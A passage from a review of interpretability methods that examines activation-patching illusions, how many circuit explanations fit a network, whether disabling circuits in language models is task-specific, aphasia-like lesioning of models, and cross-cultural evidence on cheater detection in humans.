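Ablation can make an important part look unimportant, and activation patching can do the reverse if researchers copy only some directions in a component's activations. They have good reason to copy only some, because information often lies in a subspace rather than in whole heads or neurons.

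Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0. The third carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1, which gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and replaces part of these with values from the input 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But so does copying along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve the third unit. The inputs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch spreads that difference equally over the first two units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by switching on a unit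 that the network never uses, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until copying activations along it makes the model answer as a proposed algorithm predicts. The direction was supposed to encode which name comes first. They trained one direction in an MLP block that contributes almost nothing to the circuit and another in the residual stream, through which the signal must pass. The scores below show the percentage by which copying reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

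| What the researchers copied | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect anything later in the model. It can be large in an MLP block of GPT-2 small, because the block's 3,072 neurons feed into a residual stream of only 768 numbers. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP block, as in the three-unit network, but most of the effect remained in the residual stream.

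Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects genuine explanations. In the three-unit network, they remove the disconnected part from the third unit's direction and find that the patch now changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. But they don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as the formula for patching requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot separate the two directions in this network, though not for the reason they give.

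Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer on only 4.2 per cent of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. The directions exist and patching them has these effects, but it is disputed whether the model normally uses them. The −8 per cent result for the whole MLP activation is strong evidence that it does not in this case.

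Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn that comparison into a general check. Copying a component's whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. They prove that the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect. In the MLP block, the remainder would have to contribute about −55 points. The training method tends to select such parts because it rewards larger effects. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, judged film reviews, a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of changing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole input's effect instead of maximising their own, most of the excess disappeared across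 fourteen models.

A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the information. But a direction with a larger effect than the whole component may still be used, since the component could contain two signals that normally cancel out. Even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine and support with other evidence, had a somewhat larger effect than the whole residual stream.

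### How many explanations fit?

Even if a researcher avoids all these errors and finds a circuit with a perfect score, another circuit might also have one. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out among the candidates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

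Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logical steps give this result. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer yes if either holds.

Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible circuit in the network by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of about 536 matching interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each step might happen. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the answer as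 changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer, but the number stopped falling after about four functions. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

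Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by a connection that does nothing, because a circuit did not have to be minimal to count. But this does not explain how two different algorithms could both match the network perfectly. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than language models, and that the problem might shrink with scale, but they argue that anyone who believes it does should have to show it. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

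### Flexible maps and untrained networks

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need a map between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations. *Causal abstraction* is the general theory of such comparisons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories, which is also what critics call evolutionary explanations. How well the theory avoids them depends on which maps researchers allow.

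Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof needs a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer retains all the information about the input.
- Some activation in every layer can produce each possible output.
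- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

If a layer retains everything about the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's intermediate result from the activations, even if the network never computes it. When the researcher changes that result, the map can convert the new value into whatever activations make the network give the answer the test requires. The explanation can then pass the test because the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

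The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be found from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train maps between language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects, which answers according to the order of the names. With a complex non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size on new examples, even though these models had random weights and could not do the task. The match was less accurate for the two smallest models once they were fully trained. On another task, the best non-linear map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network. One algorithm never scored much above 50 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their maps, so some matches are hard to find.

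Limiting the maps to linear ones, as most researchers do, gave more sensible results. In the largest model, a linear map approached a perfect score only as the model learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information in linear form, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not, so researchers who use only linear maps may miss real structure. Allowing more complex maps may lead them to find structure that isn't there.

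An untrained network is a useful control, because if a method finds an algorithm equally well in a trained network and in one with random weights, the result is not evidence of what the network learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for highlighting the pixels behind an image network's decision gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained. A positive result on an untrained network can still be correct. The face-selective units that Song and colleagues found in a network with shuffled weights really did respond to faces, which counts against the claim that training created the selectivity. In the random language models, by contrast, a flexible map found an algorithm that the models do not carry out.

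### Testing methods on known systems

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording argued for a stronger control in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor family used in early Atari games and the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's results against how the chip works.

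"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each of a simulated chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Some transistors were essential to just one game. But the transistors perform elementary operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game may depend on an operation that the others don't need. The experiment correctly showed that these transistors contribute to the game, but a neuroscientist who found the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that they form a module dedicated to it. Other methods did no better. For example, the activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although representing brightness was not their function.

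A defender of lesion studies can reply that a processor is an unfair comparison. Its designers built it to run any program, and the games are stored in memory, so it shouldn't be expected to have parts dedicated to one game. In a brain or a neural network, learning changes the connections. The study therefore shows that lesions can mislead even when the data are perfect, but not how often they mislead in brains. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems like this before relying on them elsewhere. Plaut's simulation of reading was a similar test of double dissociations.

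Interpretability researchers can build such test systems by compiling a program into a transformer's weights. Miller and colleagues used one that computes, at each point in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. In earlier work, three automated methods had failed to recover its known circuit fully. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to a single connection, which carries each character's position. Positions are the same for every text, so replacing the connection's value with its value on another text changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) destroys the information. The earlier researchers had listed the connections needed under zero ablation, but the methods they tested used values from other texts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the list and the methods, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

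Even when researchers know exactly how a system works, they have to specify what a circuit is supposed to explain before they can judge whether it is correct. A method for finding circuits must at least work on compiled programs, but these are small and tidy, so the method may still fail on a trained model with backup components and overlapping signals.

### Is it enough to predict and control?

Some researchers would accept more than one explanation. On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss as one response to their results, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, describe the same motions with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues read part of the reply to Makelov and colleagues as taking this pragmatic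 view. If patching a direction reliably changes a model's answer, someone who only wants to change the answer need not care whether the model normally uses that direction.

This is a reasonable standard if the explanations agree about everything the user wants to do, but often they agree only on the tests run so far. Researchers can change a fact a model has learned by making a small edit to the weights of an MLP block, and such edits can work even in blocks where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that an edit can create a new pathway, much as their misleading patch did. They also cite evidence that edits to a single fact often fail to carry over to facts that follow from it. Someone who tested only the edited sentence would think the explanation had passed, and would discover the mistake when asking a related question.

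The example of A and B shows the same limit. The explanations "A does it" and "B does it" both predict that a circuit containing one of these parts will perform well by itself. But someone who relied on either explanation to remove the ability from the model would disable only one part, leaving at least 90 per cent of the performance intact. The pragmatic standard is also harder to meet when the claim is that a module exists, because that claim is about which part of the system performs the task. Two explanations that assign the task to different parts cannot both be true, however well each predicts the output.

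## Does disabling a circuit impair only the task it is meant for?

A circuit that contributes to one task may also contribute to others. To measure specificity, researchers have to disable the circuits for several tasks, one at a time, and test performance on all the tasks after each change.

### A table of circuits and tasks

The results form a table with a row for each disabled circuit and a column for each task. In this invented example, each cell gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

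| Disabled circuit | Addition | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Names | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Colours | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Addition and names show a double dissociation, because disabling either circuit harms its own task much more than disabling the other circuit does. The colours task may simply be fragile, since its column shows that disabling any of the three circuits ruins it. The colours circuit's row alone makes the circuit look as specific as the other two, because disabling it lowers the score on its own task by 50 points and on the others by only 10.

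In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani therefore compare the numbers within a column. If Δ(A, B) is the accuracy lost on task A when they disable the circuit for task B, the specificity gap for task A is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B.

In the example, the gap is 40 points for addition and for names, but only 5 for colours.

### Components or neurons

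Li and Subramani studied five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying indirect objects, finding an object's colour in a passage, answering easy school science questions, and answering hard ones.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer, and took the top 10 per cent of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once with individual MLP neurons, using two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Then they disabled each task's circuit by replacing its outputs with zeros, and tested the model on 200 new examples.

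| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra harm compared with disabling random parts (share of original accuracy) | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits were made of components, disabling another task's circuit harmed a task about as much as disabling its own. Neuron circuits were far more specific, but most neurons in one example's circuit did not recur in other examples' circuits. The results were similar when the researchers replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

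The size of the units largely explains the result for components. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit of the top 10 per cent has 24 components, and EAP-IG chose only MLP blocks for the addition circuit and mostly MLP blocks for the others. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks can do very little, so the specificity gap could hardly have been large. The problem is less extreme in Llama-3.2-3B, but its addition circuit still included every MLP block.

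A circuit could also contain a dedicated part alongside shared ones. Li and Subramani checked this by separating the components shared by two tasks' circuits from those found in only one. For most tasks, disabling the components found only in that task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as its own, or more. Addition was the exception. Disabling the components found only in its circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

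The neuron circuits were not cleanly separate either. In Gemma 2 2B, they contained about 2,200 neurons on average, less than 1 per cent of the total. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 100 per cent on addition and by 55 to 72 per cent on the colour and science tasks. But disabling another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 per cent.

Disabling the neuron circuit for indirect objects had no effect on that task, and a further experiment suggests why. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Disabling the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy on indirect objects at 100 per cent. When they instead disabled each example's own top 10 per cent of features, the log-probability of the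 right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A circuit made only of recurring parts can therefore omit the ones that determine the answer.

The two estimation methods also produced different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. For components, the overlap averaged 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. So whether a component is included in a circuit can depend more on the method than on the task.

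### Four domains of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about modules in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks that they grouped into four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

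Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers gave every MLP neuron a score,

score = (z − z′) × ∂L/∂z,

where z and z′ are the neuron's activations on the two versions and L is the difference between the logits of the two answers. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to the two versions and the model's answer is sensitive to that neuron. The top 0.1 per cent of neurons for a task came to between 1,311 and 2,523, depending on the model.

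They then took the top neurons for one task and disabled them while the model did a different task, by giving them the values they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 when they did not. The results for each domain, in percentage points, were:

| Domain | Tasks | Its neurons, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
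|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is a clear double dissociation between language and the other domains, and it fits the patients with severe aphasia who could still do arithmetic. The evidence for a separate social domain is weaker, because neither of its comparisons was statistically significant. Formal reasoning also raises the headline figure of 25.9 points, because it has so many tasks that it supplies about two thirds of the pairs within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be 19 points. Nine of the formal tasks are forms of arithmetic, some differing only in whether the numbers appear as digits or words. These near-duplicates do not fully explain the pattern, since Han and colleagues report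 that mathematics and code also share more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do.

The scoring method makes modules easier to find. A neuron that has the same activation on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 gets a score of zero, even if the model couldn't do sums without it. Neurons that detect a sum, or that do something every task needs, may therefore be left out of the comparison. The researchers also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, which leaves out their activity while the model processed the question.

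The size of the losses depends on how the researchers disabled the neurons. Giving a neuron its value from the other version of the problem not only removes information but also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this method caused losses of 5.6 to 32.9 points within a domain, while using zeros or average values caused losses of only 1.5 to 8.5 points. With zeros or averages, losses across domains were mostly under 1 point, so the neurons still mattered more within their own domain. But the model could do most of each task without them, which suggests that many other neurons contribute, or that other parts compensate.

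### Checks on the data

The four domains also differ in vocabulary. For example, physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore ran their analysis on GPT-2 small, which represents the meanings of words but cannot solve most of the problems. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77 per cent of the time in language, but only 3 to 9 per cent in the other domains. Guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time. The analysis separated language from the other domains but did not distinguish the three domains of reasoning.

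They conclude that the division depends on the ability to do the tasks and does not come from the data. The control shows that the method does not find four domains in every model given these problems. It is weaker evidence about what the neurons do in a model that succeeds, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions, which left the method little difference to trace.

A second check compared the wording of the problems. The researchers grouped tasks by shared neurons, and the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level. Grouping tasks by sentence similarity gave 0.39, and cruder measures of vocabulary gave 0.04 to 0.36. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than their wording would predict. This effect was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations after the researchers adjusted for the cruder measures, but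 only 0.14 after they adjusted for sentence similarity, so similar meaning may account for a good part of the overlap.

All of these measures compare the questions, but the answers also differ by domain, since arithmetic problems end in numbers and several of the social ones end in emotions. The method scores neurons just before the answer, so some of the overlap may reflect the type of word the model is about to produce. Tasks that require different reasoning but have the same possible answers would help test this.

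Han and colleagues also claim that the division mirrors the human brain, because each domain corresponds to a known brain network. But they assigned tasks to networks by what researchers generally believe those networks do, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured people's brain responses to many of the tasks. Their results support a division by type of problem. Researchers can still test the prediction that each problem would activate the expected network in a person.

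Earlier studies had compared broader categories or found less clear results. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed the method Fedorenko uses to locate language areas in people. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that ablating the units AlKhamissi's team found significantly impaired performance on language tasks. According to Han and colleagues, the method gave mixed results for reasoning.

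In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared formal tasks, which involve grammar, word forms and word meanings, with functional tasks, which use language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines formal competence by the computations in the human language network. Han and colleagues describe the 2025 result as some degree of separation between formal and functional tasks, and object that the functional category combines abilities that depend on different networks in people.

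### Directions instead of neurons

Two tasks can use separate information even if they use all the same neurons. Suppose a network needs a signal a for one task and b for another, and stores them in two neurons like this:

n₁ = (a + b) / √2

n₂ = (a − b) / √2

Disabling either neuron damages both signals. But a equals (n₁ + n₂) / √2 and b equals (n₁ − n₂) / √2, so a researcher can remove only the direction that carries a and leave b intact. The two tasks then dissociate perfectly, even though neither neuron is specialised.

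Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in recurrent networks trained on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 experiment on clustered units. Some networks used tanh, an activation function that levels off and had produced few specialised clusters in that experiment. Others used softplus, which does not level off.

For a pair of tasks, they divided each network's activations into two subspaces, one for each task, using three increasingly flexible methods. The strictest assigned whole neurons to one task or the other. The second rotated the activations first, as in the example above, and the third allowed a limited range of other linear transformations. They trained the rotations and transformations so that each subspace contained enough information for its own task. Then they set one subspace to zero throughout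 a trial and measured performance on both tasks.

Their main comparison was between responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and deciding which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored the results with an index that rises with harm to the intended task and falls with harm to the other:

| How they divided the activations | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
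| After a more general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

About 30 per cent of the neurons in the tanh networks were specialised, compared with 74 per cent in the softplus networks, but disabling them harmed the other task so much that no selective effect remained. The index is clearly higher for subspaces than for neurons, so a lack of dedicated neurons does not show that two tasks depend on the same information. These two tasks have almost nothing in common, which should make a dissociation easier to find, yet it was still weaker than in the softplus networks.

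The abstract also reports dissociations "under subspace ablation" in image and language models, but the main experiments on those models measured retrieval, not the effects of ablation. Saha and colleagues collected pictures of the same scenes in different artistic styles, and trained one subspace to represent the scene and another to represent the style. They then looked for each picture's nearest neighbours in both subspaces. In one image model, Swin-Base, pictures with the same style turned up 16 times as often among the neighbours in the style subspace as among those in the scene subspace. Pictures of the same scene turned up five times as often in the scene subspace as in the style subspace. When the researchers could only assign whole neurons to each subspace, there was almost no difference.

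Saha and colleagues obtained similar results in small language models, where they looked for sentences with the same structure to study grammar and for paraphrases to study meaning. So researchers can separate these kinds of information in a model's activations, but, as with Haxby's brain scans, this does not show that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues say the next step is to test whether removing the scene subspace impairs object recognition but not judgements of texture.

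If dedicated subspaces turn out to be common, lesion studies will be a poor way to find them. A stroke destroys neighboring neurons but cannot remove one direction from the activity of a whole population. A brain might therefore contain two separable mechanisms that studies of patients with brain damage could not tell apart.

### Aphasia as a model for damage

Some researchers have compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. If damage to different parts of a model produced these two patterns, that would suggest separate mechanisms for grammar and meaning.

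In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an ordinary transformer and a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the mixture-of-experts model has 64 small MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them. The researchers trained copies of both models on transcripts of patients with each type of aphasia and identified the units most involved in learning each type. They then disabled up to 2 per cent of those units in the original models.

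Disabling these units did more harm than disabling random ones. In the ordinary transformer, the two kinds of lesion lowered scores on a clinical language test by similar amounts, while in the mixture-of-experts model the Wernicke lesions lowered them more. The researchers think this shows that experts make language functions easier to separate. But they combined all parts of the test into one score, so the difference might mean only that one lesion was more severe. They illustrate the different types of impairment with answers to a single question.

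Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, recorded individual symptoms instead. They set some or all of the weights in one matrix of a single layer to zero, in five models with about a billion parameters each, and had another language model check the answers for up to 21 symptoms. Damage to attention and damage to MLP blocks produced slightly different mixtures of symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 per cent of answers after attention damage and in 59.4 per cent after MLP damage. Answers after MLP damage were more often vague or off topic.

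The damaged models did not resemble patients very closely. Their answers got stuck in repetition 43.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for the human texts. People had trouble finding words much more often than the models did (22.2 per cent compared with 0.3 per cent). Of the texts that experts had scored, 50 of the 306 by people fitted a classic aphasia syndrome, compared with none of the 255 by models. Roll and colleagues conclude that the syndromes owe more to how the human brain works than to the structure of language.

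*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct test of specificity. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise types of aphasia and to distinguish them from machine-like gibberish. They then disabled attention heads in 11 models until each model's version of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resembled a chosen type. This worked in 54 of 66 attempts. But the sets of heads disabled to imitate Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped. For the same model and task, a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one, about three times the overlap expected by chance.

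The lesions damaged the model's language generally, but only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts showed the type of impairment the researchers had aimed for. They had searched for heads that produced a particular kind of answer to one prompt, and the result was specific to that prompt rather than to a function such as grammar.

Adding directions worked better than lesions. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's activations on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy people, then added that difference, or direction, to the activations of an undamaged model. On the same models, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts with directions, compared with 1 of 139 with lesions. This doesn't clearly support Saha and colleagues, because the Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar, with cosines of 0.79 to 0.90 (1 would mean identical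 directions). Adding a direction taken from patients' transcripts may also just make the model imitate them, and a model can imitate ungrammatical speech without having lost its grammar.

### Why the studies disagree

The clearest reason is the choice of unit. Li and Subramani tested circuits made of components and circuits made of neurons on the same models and tasks, and the specificity gap was a few points for components but nearly 30 for neurons. Han and colleagues tested only neurons, and their result agrees with Li and Subramani's result for neurons. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same block will still appear to share it.

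How selective the damage looks also depends on how many neurons researchers disable. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling the top 0.05 per cent lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 across domains, while disabling the top 5 per cent lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6. The ratio between the two losses fell from about 13 to 2.6, so the same method can make boundaries look sharp or blurred. This may partly explain why neuron circuits did more harm to other tasks in Li and Subramani's experiments, where the circuits were larger relative to the model.

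The studies also test for modules of different sizes. Han and colleagues never disabled a task's neurons and tested the model on that same task, because they expected the effect to be trivial. They count harm to other tasks in the same domain as evidence for a module. In Li and Subramani's table, harm to another task always counts against specificity. If neurons found with written-out sums also matter for sums in digits, that is a success by Han and colleagues' standard and a failure by Li and Subramani's. Neither standard is wrong, but a claim that a circuit is specific means little until researchers say which tasks should suffer and which should not. They should decide this before seeing the results, because otherwise they could redraw the module's boundaries to fit.

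Li and Subramani suggest that model size may also matter, because larger models might have room for a circuit that is both stable across examples and distinct from other tasks' circuits. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters and the smallest in Han and colleagues' main analysis had 24 billion, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size.

### Shared parts and useful reuse

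Some researchers have treated parts shared between tasks as a discovery. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses to identify indirect objects and to name the colours of objects have 78 per cent of their attention heads in common. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from several in the prompt and copy it, so the heads might carry out the same operation in each. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports similar reuse within grammar.

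Two tasks may share a part only because every task needs it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits for all six of Li and Subramani's tasks. One of those heads directed 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, which is unlikely to be specific to addition or science questions. To argue that two tasks share an algorithm, researchers therefore need to include unrelated tasks and show that the shared part matters less for those.

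Claiming that a part does the same thing in two tasks also requires evidence of what it computes. If an attention head copies a selected item in both tasks, changing which item it selects should change both answers in the predicted way. A test like the one Quirke used on clock times could show this by copying activations from one task into the other. Without such a test, overlap shows only that the two tasks depend on the same parts, not that those parts do the same thing in each.

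A head that copies names and colours may be a specialised mechanism for copying, even though it is not dedicated to indirect objects. The wider circuit may also still be a module in the functional sense. Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may help models generalise, because an operation learned in one context is then available in others.

### Editing a model

Editing the weights of a part that seems responsible for a fact or a behaviour may also affect other tasks that the part serves. Li and Subramani cite a 2023 study by Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, which found that such edits can have low specificity. Li and Subramani's own results suggest that changing a whole MLP block is especially risky, but they disabled entire blocks, and an edit may change only a small part of one.

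Choosing individual neurons to disable should reduce the side effects but makes it easier to miss part of the ability. In the experiment on indirect objects, disabling all 256 recurring features would not have changed the model's accuracy. Researchers therefore need to test an edit on new examples of the target task as well as on tasks it should not affect.

The losses Han and colleagues report are also larger than an editor could achieve by disabling the same neurons. They replaced each neuron's value with its value from another version of the same problem, which nobody could do for every prompt a model might receive. A permanent edit would have to set the neurons to zero, set them to their average values, or change the weights. With zeros or averages, disabling the top 0.1 per cent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by less than 9 points in every domain, so the model would keep most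 of the ability the editor wanted to remove.

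## Does the finding hold beyond the cases used to establish it?

Researchers usually establish a claim about a module on a narrow set of cases, such as students solving a card puzzle or one language model completing one kind of sentence. The claim itself is nearly always wider, and it can be wider in four ways:

- It may cover new examples of the same task, such as another tribe's law or another pair of names.
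- It may cover other tests of the same ability, such as remembering who cheated as well as choosing cards.
- It may cover other individuals, meaning other people, or the same network trained again from a different random start.
- It may cover other populations, such as another culture or another family of models.

The evidence that the cheater-detection finding generalizes is strongest for new examples, since people do well on social contracts about cassava root, pensions and borrowed cars. There is less evidence that it generalizes in other ways.

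### Harvard and the Amazon

If natural selection gave all humans a cheater-detection module, people should do well on social contracts wherever they grow up. In 2002 Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides tested this with the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in a part of the Ecuadorian Amazon that can't be reached by road or boat. Because the participants could not read, Sugiyama gave them the selection task aloud, with pictures. In a summary published by the University of California, Santa Barbara, the researchers describe the Shiwiar's performance on the cards that could reveal a cheater as identical to that of Harvard undergraduates.

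The two groups differed on the other cards. The Shiwiar were more interested in checking for possible generosity, such as someone meeting the requirement without taking the benefit. Sugiyama and his colleagues had predicted this kind of difference. Exchange cannot evolve among people who fail to notice cheaters, so the ability to detect them should be the same everywhere, while curiosity about generosity could vary with culture.

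Someone who turns over all four cards will always turn over the two that could reveal a cheater, so a high score on those two cards is weak evidence of cheater detection by itself. Cosmides and Tooby answer that the Shiwiar chose a given type of card more often when it could reveal a cheater than when it could not, a difference that random curiosity would not produce.

This is good evidence that people do not learn to detect cheaters from school, writing or a market economy. It is weaker evidence that they do not learn it at all, because exchange exists in every known culture, according to the same summary, so the Shiwiar have had as much practice at exchange as anyone.

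Studies of children have a similar limit. Paul Harris, María Núñez and Caroline Brett reported in 2001 that young children in Britain and Nepal could tell when someone had broken an agreement to swap. But Harris and Núñez had already found that three- and four-year-olds can tell when someone breaks a permission rule that involves no exchange, such as having to wear a coat to play outside. Children this young may have a general grasp of what people are allowed and required to do, and by the age of three they have also had plenty of experience of sharing and being told off.

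### How much rests on one task?

Nearly all the other evidence comes from the selection task. The Shiwiar solved an adapted version of it, R.M. did badly on it, and Ermer used versions of it in a brain scanner and in a prison. Erica Carlisle and Eldar Shafir, who questioned the cheater-detection hypothesis in 2005, also used new selection tasks. These studies test different people with the same kind of task, so if Sperber and Girotto are right that the selection task cannot test the hypothesis, their objection applies to all of them.

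A mechanism for avoiding cheaters would be of little use to someone who forgot who the cheaters were, so memory offers a different kind of test. *Adaptive Memory*, a 2013 paper, describes people as having "a unique ability to remember faces of cheaters". A 2016 paper, *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, reports a narrower effect. People remembered cheating better than cooperation only when the partner's face looked trustworthy, and there was no detectable difference when it looked untrustworthy.

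People's better memory for cheating looks partly like a general tendency to remember surprises. But if that were the whole explanation, they should also have remembered cooperation better when the partner looked untrustworthy, and they did not. A small advantage for cheating may therefore remain, although the effect was slight even with trustworthy faces.

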